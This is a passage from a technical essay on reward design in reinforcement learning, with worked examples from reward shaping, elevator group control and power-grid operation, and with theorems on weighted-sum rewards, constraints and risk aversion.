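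Both problems go away if the potential of each state is the expected return from acting optimally from there. Klassen notes that the best achievable return is then 0 from every state, which makes learning easy. For the goal 10 steps away, with +1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, this potential is 0.387 at the start and rises to 1 on the square next to the goal. Every step along the shortest route earns exactly 0, including the last one. A step the wrong way from the start immediately earns −0.074.

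This resembles the first section's reward for copying the desired policy, but it also ranks imperfect policies correctly, because each penalty matches how much worse the mistake makes the outcome. Like that reward, it requires the designer to know the answer already.

In practice the designer has to guess each state's potential. Ng, Harada and Russell tested guesses on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a reward of −1 per step, and moves that went as intended 80% of the time. They reasoned that each attempted step makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so a state's potential should be minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. This potential and one half as large both sped up learning, so the guess doesn't have to be very accurate.

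They also tried a grid on which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags the agent had collected, and the potential rose with each new one. This is a safe way to reward progress through a list of subgoals, because the agent can't collect the same flag twice and so can't keep earning reward from it, as an agent could from the three targets in the lagoon.

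DeepMind (2020) connects the boat race with the theorem by treating the targets as a shaping reward that was not based on a potential and so changed the best policy. That explains the circling, but using a potential would not have fixed it. According to OpenAI, the score was the whole reward and the game gave no points for getting around the course, so turning the target points into a potential-based reward would have given every policy the same return. The designers would first have needed a reward for finishing the race, which they had assumed the score would cover.

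### Whether other forms can work

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the form is necessary if the environment's transitions (the probabilities of moving from one state to another) can be anything, a condition given in the course notes *Inverse RL*. In some environment, an extra reward of any other form adds more to the return of one policy than to that of another. If the original reward is then chosen to favor the second policy by less than this difference, adding the extra reward makes the first policy better.

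An extra reward of another form may do no harm in a particular environment. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the designer adds 0.03 for each step closer and subtracts nothing for stepping back. At γ = 0.9, stepping back and forth forever is worth at most 0.16, so the agent goes to the goal. At γ = 0.99, doing so is worth about 1.5, and the agent never reaches the goal. A designer who knows the environment well can check for this problem, but people often use reinforcement learning because they lack that knowledge.

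### A wheeled robot and its score

The documentation for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, describes a similar mistake with a small wheeled robot that has to drive in a commanded direction. The first attempt adds a reward for forward speed to a reward for facing the right way. The documentation compares adding rewards to a logical "or", because the robot can get reward by doing either.

Suppose facing exactly the right way earns 1 and facing the opposite way earns −1. A robot driving the right way at speed 1 then earns 2 per step, 1 for its heading and 1 for its speed. A robot parked facing the right way earns 1 per step, and a robot driving in circles at speed 1 also averages 1. The best policy at that speed is still to drive the right way, but an agent partway through training can collect half the maximum reward without making progress.

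The documentation's remedy is to multiply the two terms. The parked robot then earns 0, and the circling robot averages 0. If the wheels don't slide sideways, speed multiplied by alignment is the robot's speed in the commanded direction. Without discounting, the rewards therefore telescope to the net distance the robot has covered in that direction, which is 0 after each full circle.

However, multiplying speed by alignment also rewards a robot that faces the wrong way and drives in reverse. Its speed and alignment are both negative, so their product is positive, and it earns as much as a robot driving forward. It still travels in the commanded direction, so whether this counts as a failure depends on something the reward leaves out, such as whether the robot has a camera on the front.

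People who test trained navigators often use a task metric called success weighted by path length. A failed trip scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that takes 20 steps to reach a goal 10 steps away scores 0.5. An agent that walks into the fire and one that is still wandering when time runs out both score 0. Telling these failures apart requires a separate count of how often agents enter the fire, and judging whole trips on real roads requires many more such counts.

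## Elevator control

Controlling a group of elevators is a task with no goal to reach and no failure that ends it. Passengers keep arriving, and the controller keeps deciding which car should stop where. Its designer can only judge it by how well it serves people overall, and there are several ways to measure that.

In their 1996 conference paper *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto trained controllers for a simulated building with ten floors and four cars. They simulated the afternoon rush hour, when most people are heading down to the lobby. When a car was between floors, its controller decided whether it would stop at the next floor or continue. A rough count gives about 10²² states, far too many for a table, so Crites and Barto used neural networks to estimate future penalties. In one version all four cars shared a network, and in another each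 car had its own. The controllers trained for 60,000 simulated hours, or nearly seven years, which took four days on a workstation of the time.

### Four measures of service

Crites and Barto list four things a designer might want to keep low: the average wait for a car, the average wait plus travel time, the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds, and the average squared wait. They chose the squared wait because it keeps waits short while discouraging very unequal ones. The fuller journal version, *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998), gives the example of waits of 2 and 8 seconds, which have the same average as waits of 4 and 6 seconds but a higher average square (34 versus 26).

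When nobody was traveling up from the lobby, the choice of measure didn't affect who won, because both learners beat all eight rival controllers on all four measures. It did matter once an average of two passengers per minute were also going up:

| Controller | Average wait | Wait plus travel | Waiting over 60 seconds | Average squared wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, shared network | 16.9 s | 42.7 s | 1.53% | 476 |
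| Learner, separate networks | 16.9 s | 42.7 s | 1.40% | 468 |
| FIM | 17.9 s | 48.9 s | 0.50% | 476 |
| ESA | 18.0 s | 50.0 s | 1.56% | 524 |
| SECTOR | 27.3 s | 54.8 s | 9.24% | 1,252 |

SECTOR resembles the controllers in many real buildings. FIM and ESA search for a new plan after every event, assuming that nobody else will arrive. ESA tries to empty the system as fast as possible, while FIM tries to minimize squared waiting times, as the learners do.

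FIM and the shared-network learner tie on average squared wait. The learner's passengers wait a second less on average, but about one in 65 of them waits more than a minute, against one in 200 under FIM. The average squared wait equals the square of the average wait plus the variance, so FIM's smaller spread (a standard deviation of about 12.5 seconds, against 13.8) offsets its higher average. FIM is the better choice for a manager who mainly hears from people who waited more than a minute, and the learner is better for one who cares about the average.

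A slightly better version of the shared learner, which used a separate network for each action, still had more long waits than FIM. Barto (1996), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, reports that its squared wait was 454, clearly better than FIM's, but that 1.20% of its passengers waited over a minute. With twice as much upward traffic, FIM lost its lead on long waits too, with 3.10% against 2.49% for the shared learner in the table. The learners had trained only on downward traffic, so these tests don't show how well they could have done after training on mixed traffic.

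The learners had by far the shortest total journeys, which is surprising because their penalty only covered the time before a passenger boarded. It didn't directly discourage cars from carrying riders past their floors. Crites and Barto prevented this with fixed rules that required a car to stop wherever a rider wanted to get off and to serve every rider going its way before reversing. The rules therefore specified part of the task that the reward left out.

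### Turning a measure into a reward

To keep the average wait low, a designer can penalize the controller by 1 per second for each person waiting. The penalties always add up to the total waiting time, so three people who wait 10, 20 and 30 seconds add 60. The controller has no influence over how many people arrive, so the lowest total also gives the lowest average. This is safer than penalizing a passenger's whole wait at the moment of boarding, because then a controller that never picked anyone up would never be penalized. Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, use a penalty of this kind for customers in two queues.

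This reward is Markov as long as the state includes the number of people waiting. For a reward based on squared waits, the state has to include how long each person has been waiting, just as a bonus for the tenth can required a can counter. One more second raises the square of a 5-second wait by 11, from 25 to 36, but raises the square of a 50-second wait by 101, and the number of people waiting doesn't distinguish these two cases.

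| Measure to keep low | Cost to charge | What the state must include |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1 per second for each person waiting | Number waiting |
| Average wait plus travel | 1 per second for each person waiting or riding | Numbers waiting and riding |
| Share waiting over 60 seconds | 1, once, when a wait passes 60 seconds | How long each person has waited |
| Average squared wait | 2t per second for each person who has waited t seconds | How long each person has waited |

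A suitable reward therefore exists for each measure, but under the 60-second measure, someone who has already waited 61 seconds adds no further penalty. The best policy may then be to leave that person waiting and collect people who can still board within a minute. With the squared wait, picking up a passenger becomes more urgent the longer they wait.

Crites and Barto also tested networks that didn't receive the elapsed times. With detailed information about the other cars, the average squared wait was 370 when the networks received the time since each button press, and 471 when they received only whether each button had been pressed. With cruder information about the other cars, the networks without elapsed times did slightly better, with an average of 409 compared with 428. Each result came from a single training run, so the differences are noisy.

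### Squared or cubed

The table above gives a cost of 2t per second for the squared wait, because adding up 2t from 0 to W gives W². Crites and Barto describe something else. In their 1996 paper, the cost at each moment is the sum of the squared waits so far, so a passenger who has waited t seconds adds t² per second. Without discounting, a wait of W seconds then costs

∫₀ᵂ t² dt = W³/3.

The journal version gives the same cost rate as the shorter paper and uses it in the formulas for the learning updates, so the shorter paper's wording was not a mistake. The learners therefore trained on a cost closer to the cube of the waiting time, although the result tables show the squared waiting time.

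The two can disagree. Suppose one policy makes two passengers wait 30 seconds each, while another makes them wait 10 and 40.

| | 30 and 30 seconds | 10 and 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 30 | 25 |
| Average squared wait | 900 | 850 |
| Average of W³/3 | 9,000 | 10,833 |

The second policy has a lower average wait and a lower average squared wait, but a higher cost under Crites and Barto's formulas. Their discounting reduces the difference but does not remove it. At their discount rate of 1% per second, a 60-second wait has about 6.4 times the cost of a 30-second one, discounted to the moment the passenger arrives. The ratio would be 4 if waits were squared and 8 if they were cubed.

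The training cost was therefore a good proxy for the task metric, since the learners did so well on squared waits. In mixed traffic, however, they left about three times as many people waiting over a minute as FIM did, even though their cost penalized long waits more severely than the squared wait FIM was designed to minimize. The unfamiliar upward traffic or imperfect learning is a more likely cause than the reward.

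### Passengers the system cannot see

A real elevator system detects when someone presses a button, but not how many people join the queue afterwards. The simulator records everyone's exact arrival time. Crites and Barto trained some learners with these true waiting times, but used them only to calculate the reward, so the finished controller could run without them. They trained others with waiting times estimated from what a real system can detect.

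The program estimates how often people join each queue from the time between the last pickup and the next button press. If that was 50 seconds, it estimates one arrival every 50 seconds, so a button that has been lit for 100 seconds implies about two more people behind the first. A press one second after a pickup would imply a new passenger every second and an enormous penalty, so Crites and Barto capped the estimate at one person every 25 seconds. The cap kept learning stable but made the estimated queues too short at the busiest times in their simulation, when someone headed for the lobby arrived on each upper floor about every 17 seconds.

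Using estimated waits instead of true ones did little harm. In the journal version, the average squared wait was 332 with true waits and 342 with estimated ones, while in the conference paper the estimates had given somewhat better results. The share of passengers waiting over a minute was 0.07% with true waits and 0.16% with estimates. The estimate treats everyone in a queue as served once a car arrives, so anyone left behind by a full car would count as a new arrival when they pressed the button again.

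Learning took a lot of experience even though the penalty arrives almost continuously, unlike a reward for reaching a goal. Each car receives the penalty for the whole building, so it can't gain by leaving an awkward pickup to another car, but most of that penalty depends on the other three cars. With separate networks and downward traffic only, the average squared wait was 581 after about 950 hours of training and 313 after 60,000 hours. FIM, which needed no training, scored 359.

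### Six rewards balanced by hand

In *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) simulated the six elevators and fifteen floors of a building at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, using button presses recorded there in June 2023. Their agent acts only when someone calls an elevator, choosing which car or cars to send. Its reward combines six terms, which they balanced by hand, rather than using a single measure of service. The last column converts each term into seconds of one passenger's time.

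| When | Reward | Equivalent in passenger time |
|---|---|---|
| Every 0.1 seconds, for each person waiting or riding | −0.01 | 0.1 s lost |
| Every 0.1 seconds, for each moving car | −0.01 | 0.1 s lost |
| A passenger boards | +2 | 20 s gained |
| A passenger gets off | +2 | 20 s gained |
| A full car stops for a call | −10 | 100 s lost |
| The agent sends no car to a call (possible in one version only) | −100 | 1,000 s lost |

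The weights act as exchange rates. Running a car for one second costs as much as delaying one passenger for a second, and a designer who wanted to save more energy would have to change that rate and train again. (The power grid case takes up goals that no set of weights can capture.)

The rewards for boarding and getting off are meant to give the agent earlier feedback. If everyone eventually completes one trip, these rewards add 4 per passenger whatever the agent does, so without discounting they don't change the ranking of policies. But they make the total reward a poor measure of service when traffic varies. Ignoring the penalty for running the cars, a trip increases the total if it takes less than 40 seconds from the passenger's arrival to their exit. When Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet made the arriving groups 1.5 times as large, both their agent and the rule-based controller collected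 more reward, although the agent's passengers waited longer.

At normal traffic levels, the agent saved about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%, compared with ETD, a type of rule-based controller still used in many buildings. ETD sends the car that adds the least total time for the new passenger and those it is already serving. The agent used more energy than ETD, and much of its advantage came from sending more than one car to a call. A version limited to one car per call did slightly better than ETD overall, with similar waits and energy use. The 10% gain therefore depends partly on valuing passengers' time highly enough, relative to energy, to justify the extra trips.

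*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a set of test environments based on practical problems, includes an elevator task with a much simpler reward. A single elevator serves five floors in one-hour episodes. The agent loses 1 per second for each person waiting or riding, and gets a bonus for each person it delivers to the ground floor. Salaorni and colleagues call the bonus "not strictly necessary" but say that it speeds up learning.

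The reward has no energy penalty to balance, but it also has no penalty for passengers who take the stairs. A queue holds at most three people, and anyone who finds it full leaves. A floor that the elevator never visits therefore adds a penalty of at most 3 per second, however many people give up. Losing those passengers lowers the total reward only because the agent misses the bonus, so the bonus may change which policy is best as well as how fast the agent learns.

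The paper also describes the queue term both as the number of people waiting and as their total waiting time so far. If the penalty is applied every second, the number of people adds up to their total wait, while the waiting time so far adds up to about half the sum of their squared waits. The designers probably meant the number of people, since the state includes only counts.

### Discounting by the clock

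The pole balancer and the navigator made one decision per time step, so it made no difference whether γ applied to steps or to decisions. An elevator may make its next decision in one second or in thirty. With γ = 0.95 per decision, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for 95% of its full value if one decision comes before it and 60% if ten do. An agent could reduce the weight of future penalties by making more decisions.

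Bradtke and Duff avoid this by discounting according to elapsed time. They multiply a penalty t seconds in the future by e^(−βt), so a larger β makes later penalties count for less. Crites and Barto used β = 0.01 per second, so a penalty one minute away counts for about 55% of its full value, and one five minutes away for about 5%.

In Amsterdam, however, a fixed discount per decision worked better than a discount based on time, giving higher rewards and shorter waits. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet explain that calls can come 0.1 seconds apart at busy times and hours apart at night. With time-based discounting, estimated future rewards therefore count almost fully after one decision and hardly at all after another, which makes learning unstable. The agent also can do little to exploit the fixed discount, because passengers determine when it makes decisions.

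The experiment may have compared two planning horizons as well as two kinds of discounting. Decisions were on average 328 intervals of 0.1 seconds apart, and Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet calculate that an average discount of 0.95 per decision corresponds to about 0.99999 per interval. The correct figure is about 0.99984. If they trained with 0.99999, the time-based agent planned nearly three hours ahead and the other agent about eleven minutes.

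### Average reward

A building manager wants a wait five minutes from now to count as much as a wait now. But with discounting at β = 0.01, saving one passenger a second now counts as much as saving 20 passengers a second each five minutes from now. Average reward treats both moments equally. It also ignores the start-up period, which hardly matters in a building that operates for decades.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) makes a more basic objection to discounting in endless tasks, which is that when a neural network can't represent every policy, the best one it can represent may not be well defined. For example, one policy might have the lower discounted cost starting from a crowded building, and another starting from an empty one. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much each starting state counts.

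The discount has no effect on the ranking if states are weighted by how often each policy visits them, which is the obvious choice. The cost at any moment appears in the discounted totals from all earlier moments, with weights that add up to 1/β. The weighted discounted cost is therefore the average cost per second divided by β, so policies rank exactly as they do by average cost.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) likewise objects that discounted solutions depend on where the agent starts. A designer could reduce the problem by discounting very slowly, but this makes learning harder. In the simulated rush hour, about three people are waiting at any moment. If the cost is the number waiting and β = 0.001, the expected future cost is around 3,000 from every state. A good decision to stop might reduce that by ten, so the network has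 to detect a small difference between two large numbers.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found that all the standard algorithms they tested did poorly with very slow discounting. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward helped considerably, because it removes a large number that the values of all states have in common. Performance still fell as the discount factor approached 1, but less sharply. They also found that learners generally did much better when the environment occasionally reset to a starting state, which got them out of situations they couldn't escape. An office elevator has a similar reset every night, when the building empties.

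When decisions take different amounts of time, the average reward should be the total reward divided by the total time. If it were averaged per decision, the agent could lower its average penalty by making more decisions. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, knew of only two earlier learning algorithms for this setting. They propose a modified harmonic mean of the reward rates at each step, and report better results in a small test problem and in Bitcoin trading. Their example is a car that covers the same distance at 20 and then at 40 kilometers per hour, and so averages about 27. The harmonic mean is right only when the distances are equal. A car that goes 10 kilometers at 20 and 80 kilometers at 40 averages 36. An elevator's decisions don't all carry the same penalty, so dividing the totals is safer.

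In *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) proved that a version of Q-learning converges to solutions of the equation for the best average reward, even when decisions vary in length. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good. It doesn't cover neural networks like those Crites and Barto needed for the 10²² states in their elevator problem.

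## Power grid operation

Running a high-voltage electricity grid means avoiding a failure, as in pole balancing, and limiting penalties that build up continuously, as in elevator control.

Each transmission line can carry only so much power before it overheats. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that an overloaded line can sag dangerously close to the ground or damage equipment, so it is often better to disconnect it. The power it carried then spreads over the remaining lines and may overload those too. If this continues, the grid blacks out. Operators must also keep the voltage in a safe range and match generation to demand. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as transmitting power as cost-effectively as possible while keeping people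 and equipment safe.

An operator can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines, generators and consumers connect inside a substation, or by having power plants change their output. Changing the connections costs almost nothing because it only takes a few switches, but there can be tens of thousands of possible arrangements. Changing output costs money. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) distinguishes redispatching, in which chosen plants produce more or less, from curtailment, which usually means limiting wind or solar power.

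The operator therefore has several aims that can conflict, and a designer has to turn them into a single number.

### How a competition scored grid operators

In 2019 RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN. The simulated grid had 20 lines in the first year and 59 the next, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe a later round in 2020, in which each episode was a week divided into 2,016 five-minute steps. An episode ended early if any consumer lost supply. The organizers ranked agents by their average score over 24 test weeks:

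| Result for the week | Score |
|---|---|
| Blackout at the start | −100 |
| Same cost as an agent that does nothing | 0 |
| Week completed | 80 |
| Week completed, with operating costs cut by a further 20% | 100 |

The score is based on the total operating cost. The scoring code of Grid2Op, the simulator behind the competitions, prices all unmet demand after a blackout at the rate of the most expensive generator. It then converts the total into a score by linear interpolation between the fixed points in the table.

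These lines have different slopes, so the score penalizes risk in some weeks and rewards it in others, depending on when an idle agent would fail. Suppose demand and running costs are steady, and doing nothing leads to a blackout after 20% of the week. An agent that always survives 20% of the week scores 0. One that fails immediately half the time and otherwise survives 40% lasts equally long on average, but its average score is −40. If doing nothing instead works for 80% of the week, an agent that always survives 80% scores 0, while one that survives either 60% or the whole week, with equal probability, averages 27.5. As with the discount in pole balancing, probably nobody chose this treatment of risk.

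The scoring scale is different again for weeks that an agent could complete by doing nothing. In the forum post *0 Score Issue* (djmax008, 2020), a competitor asked why an agent had scored 0 after avoiding a blackout for an entire scenario. An organizer replied that this was not a bug, because doing nothing would also have avoided a blackout and the agent had not reduced costs. The number of weeks that ended in a blackout therefore can't be worked out from the winning team's averages of 59.26 and 51.06 in the two tracks of the 2020 competition.

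The version of the code in Grid2Op's documentation also contains a bug. It should calculate the energy lost in transmission by subtracting demand from production, but it subtracts demand from itself. The cost needed for a score of 100 is therefore zero, and an agent that cut operating costs by 20% would score only 84. If the 2020 rankings used the same line of code, the competition rewarded savings less than its organizers intended.

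Competitors could train their agents on any reward, and the score served only as the task metric. Grid2Op warns that the raw operating cost "must not" be used as a reward, in part because a lower cost is better, while agents maximize reward.

### A month in five-minute steps

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built a standard set of test tasks on the same simulator, with episodes of a month instead of a week. They also gave every agent the same reward:

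R = α × survival + β × overload + η × cost

The survival term is a fixed amount for each step the grid keeps running. The overload term adds up the spare capacity on all the lines, counting overloads as negative. The cost term is zero or negative and covers redispatching and energy losses.

Because the overload term is a sum, spare capacity on quiet lines can offset an overload elsewhere, even though the overloaded line may still start a blackout. The formula also has no separate penalty for a blackout. The agent receives zero reward after one, which is better than continuing if it expects the weighted sum to stay negative. The example of the fire near the goal has the same problem.

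Marchesini and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each weight and kept the values that performed best. Survival got 0.1 and overload 0.3, while cost got 0.3 when the agent operated switches and 0.6 when it adjusted power plants. With a cost weight of 0.6, a step at the maximum cost loses 0.6, and the other two terms can add at most 0.4. Such steps may be rare, but during a long run of them the agent would earn more reward by letting the grid fail.

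They report no results for the other weights, so the search doesn't show how much the weights matter. It also doesn't show that the chosen weights balance money and safety correctly, because the benchmark measures how long the grid stays up. Although they measured survival, they kept the smallest of the three survival weights they tried. This may be because the overload term gave better guidance, since it changes long before a blackout.

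The discount factor was chosen by the same kind of search, and γ = 0.9 did best. With five-minute steps, a reward an hour away then counts for 28% of its full value, and one a day away counts for practically nothing. The agent therefore optimizes over a horizon of about an hour, although its performance is judged over a month.

On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best standard learner kept the power on for 74% of the month on average. Adding a fixed rule that does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit raised this to 99%. On the larger grids, no agent in the main results averaged more than 29%, even with such rules.

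### Many rewards, similar results

There is no agreed reward for this task. Van der Sar and colleagues list the rewards behind about 17 published agents, and few of them match. One agent's only reward is 1 for each step without a blackout. Others are rewarded for spare capacity, low energy losses or a low load on the busiest line. The penalty for a blackout ranges from 0 to 300. The agent that won in 2023 received a bonus of 4 whenever it chose to do nothing, while the rest of its reward for an ordinary step never exceeded 2. The designers wrote all these rewards by hand, but programs can also search for grid rewards, as the driving case will show.

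Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same algorithm with six different rewards on the 14-substation grid. They trained some agents on a quiet grid and others against a simulated opponent that disconnects lines. The table shows how both groups performed on the quiet grid.

| Reward based on | Episodes completed, quiet training | Steps survived, quiet training | Steps survived, training with an opponent |
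|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step survived | 78% | 88% | 69% |
| Spare capacity on lines | 79% | 87% | 58% |
| Spare capacity, plus large bonus and penalty at the end | 81% | 89% | 45% |
| Load on the busiest line | 75% | 86% | 46% |
| Energy losses | 72% | 84% | 57% |
| Overloaded and disconnected lines | 76% | 86% | 74% |

They conclude that the choice of reward made very little difference, which is true for the agents trained on a quiet grid. Raising the line load at which the agent starts to act from 95% to 99% of the limit increased the steps survived from 87% to 97%, more than any change of reward did. After training with an opponent, however, the results ranged from 45% to 74%. Some of these agents were still improving when training stopped, so the gap may partly reflect how quickly agents learn from each reward.

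The comparison is informative about guidance but not about how to define the task, because the agents never had to decide how much to pay for a safer grid, which is an operator's real difficulty. They could only operate switches, which costs almost nothing, and the test measured survival.

### Only weighted sums

The RL2Grid reward is a weighted sum, like the six-term elevator reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, in an important sense, no reward formula can capture a more complicated preference between safety and cost.

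Suppose a task has several rewards R₁ to Rₖ, all with the same discount factor, and let J₁ to Jₖ be a policy's expected returns under them. Suppose also that the task ranks policies only by these expected returns. The theorem is that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

gives it too. If no weights work, no Markov reward works.

The reason is that expected returns are linear. For any policy, we can list how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less because of the discount. An expected return is this list multiplied by the rewards and added up. Two policies with the same J₁ to Jₖ must tie under the new reward, because the task doesn't distinguish them. A linear quantity that stays the same whenever J₁ to Jₖ stay the same has to be a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant. (Most of the proof goes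 into showing that real policies produce enough different lists for this step to be valid.)

Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem allows more complicated formulas within a single step. A reward can include the square of each line's overload, or the load on the busiest line, because these are facts about the current state. The theorem restricts only how a task combines the expected totals.

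### A reliability threshold

Grid operators might well have a preference that no weighted sum can express. Suppose they want at least a 99% chance of getting through the month without a blackout, and want the cheapest policy that achieves this. Between two policies that fall short, they prefer the more reliable one, whatever it costs.

| Policy | Chance of no blackout | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
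| A | 95% | 10 million |
| B | 97% | 10 million |
| C | 99.2% | 14 million |
| D | 99.8% | 14 million |

Let w be the weight on reliability. A and B cost the same and both miss the threshold, so B has to rank higher because it is more reliable, which requires w to be positive. C and D also cost the same, but both meet the threshold, so they have to tie, which requires w to be zero. No weight satisfies both conditions, and by the theorem no other Markov reward can produce the ranking either.

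Skalse and Abate show that there are few exceptions. A reward function can express the ranking if all policies fall on the same side of the threshold, since then only one of the two aims matters, or if the two aims always agree about which policy is better.

A real operator would probably prefer D to C, since the extra reliability is free. But using reliability to break ties doesn't solve the problem. Above the threshold, a tiny saving would still have to outweigh a large gain in reliability, while below it, a tiny gain in reliability would have to outweigh a large saving. A weighted sum can't do both, because it uses the same exchange rate between money and reliability everywhere.

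### Strict priorities and worst cases

Some operators might put safety strictly first and consider cost only when two policies are equally safe. A weighted sum of safety and cost can't express this ranking, because for any finite weight on safety, a large enough saving outweighs a small enough loss of safety. It can still identify the best policy if there are finitely many states and actions. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, so any two that differ in safety differ by at least some fixed amount, and a large enough weight ranks them all correctly. Errors remain only among randomized policies, which can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts.

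Worst-case aims are harder to express with a reward. Suppose an operator is responsible for two regions and judges a policy by the less reliable one. One policy protects only the north, another protects only the south, and a third chooses between them by a coin toss at the start of each month. The third is best by this standard because it gives both regions some protection. But its expected return under any single reward is the average of the other two, so a reward can make it tie with them but can't rank it above both.

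### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who can't say how much money a given gain in reliability is worth can often set a limit instead. A constrained decision process adds to the usual reward one or more quantities, called costs, that the agent must keep below set limits on average. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet the limits.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. The algorithm maximizes

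expected return − λ × (expected cost − limit)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the size of the penalty. While the agent exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises λ. When the agent is below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ again, though never below zero. The designer chooses the limit, and the algorithm looks for the exchange rate.

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum, which seems to conflict with the theorem. Suppose a cheap policy costs 10 million a month and has a blackout in 2% of months, while a careful policy costs 20 million and never has one. The limit is 1%. The best policy that respects it uses each of the two half the time, which costs 15 million on average. Now set λ to 5 million per percentage point of blackout risk:

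| Policy | Blackout risk | Cost | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 2% | 10 million | 20 million |
| Careful | 0% | 20 million | 20 million |
| Half and half | 1% | 15 million | 20 million |
| Careful but wasteful | 0% | 21 million | 21 million |

The half-and-half policy is optimal under this penalty, as it should be. (The limit adds the same amount to every policy, so the table omits it.) But the other policies are ranked in the wrong order. The cheap policy ranks above the wasteful one, even though the cheap policy breaks the limit and the wasteful one doesn't.

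The best policy can be correct because it depends on having the right trade-off rate only at the point where the limit starts to bind. Ranking all policies correctly would require a different rate on each side of the limit. In a finite problem, a suitable λ always exists as long as some policy respects the limit.

However, the cheap policy also ties for first place. If λ is slightly too low, the cheap policy is the only best one, and if λ is slightly too high, the careful policy is. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ may therefore alternate between them, so the designer can't simply use whichever policy it ends with.

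Constrained processes can express more than a single reward in another sense. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura about tasks that divide policies into good and bad. For some of these tasks, limits can be set that only the good policies respect, but no Markov reward makes only the good policies optimal.

### What happened when RL2Grid added limits

Marchesini and colleagues tested two constrained versions of the 14-substation task. One limits failures to meet demand and breaks that split the grid into separate parts. The other limits the total number of line overloads and the disconnections they cause. The researchers trained agents with a Lagrangian version of PPO, a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

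The constrained agents failed to control even this small grid. They kept exceeding the limits and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without limits. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made it harder to learn to run the grid at all.

The choice of limits may have contributed to the algorithm's poor results. In the main text, the limit for the first version is zero. If even the best policy has some chance of a blackout, no policy can respect that limit, and the penalty weight λ keeps growing until the penalty far outweighs the reward. In the second version, a blackout ends the episode and stops the count of overloads, so an agent can lower its total by causing an early blackout. The supplement gives the limits as 0 and 50 but assigns the zero to the second version, so it isn't clear which limits the agents had. The algorithm struggled with these tasks, but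 the experiment doesn't show that limits are a bad way to specify them.

### Rare disasters

Maximizing expected returns also causes trouble when failures are rare and very costly. Suppose a policy saves 1 million a month but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of a blackout that costs 500 million. The expected loss is only half a million a month, so an agent that minimizes expected cost takes the risk, though many operators would not.

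For a single recognizable event like this, the designer can increase the penalty. If the penalty for a blackout is 2 billion, the agent turns the gamble down. A disaster that builds up gradually is harder to handle, such as a month in which many moderate losses together exceed what the operator can afford. The designer then wants the agent to be cautious about the total loss.

Skalse and Abate give a simple example of risk aversion over total return. A person might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such a preference with a concave function, such as the square root. The sure return is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66.

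If there is only one reward, the designer can make the new return the square root of the old one by taking the square root of that reward. This doesn't work when several rewards add up over time, because the sum of their square roots is generally not the square root of their total. For example, rewards of 4 and 5 total 9, whose square root is 3, but their separate square roots add up to about 4.24.

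A second theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that no other choice of numbers would work. If two rewards have the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5 and rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Such a change doesn't alter the attitude to risk.

A small case shows why. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose three actions are always available, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Taking the middle action forever returns

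1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

and taking the best action once and the worst one forever after also returns 2. A new reward that preserves the order must make these two sequences tie as well. If it gives a, b and c for the three actions, the first sequence returns 2b and the second returns c + a. So 2b = a + c, and b has to lie exactly halfway between a and c, just as 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2. Square roots (0, 1 and 1.41) break this rule, and would rank the first sequence above the second.

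The condition on γ ensures that there are enough such ties. When γ is at least 0.5, an agent that switches between two rewards can reach every return between the two extremes, much as binary digits can represent any number. With a smaller γ, it can't reach some of those returns. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem holds then, but designers rarely use such a small γ.

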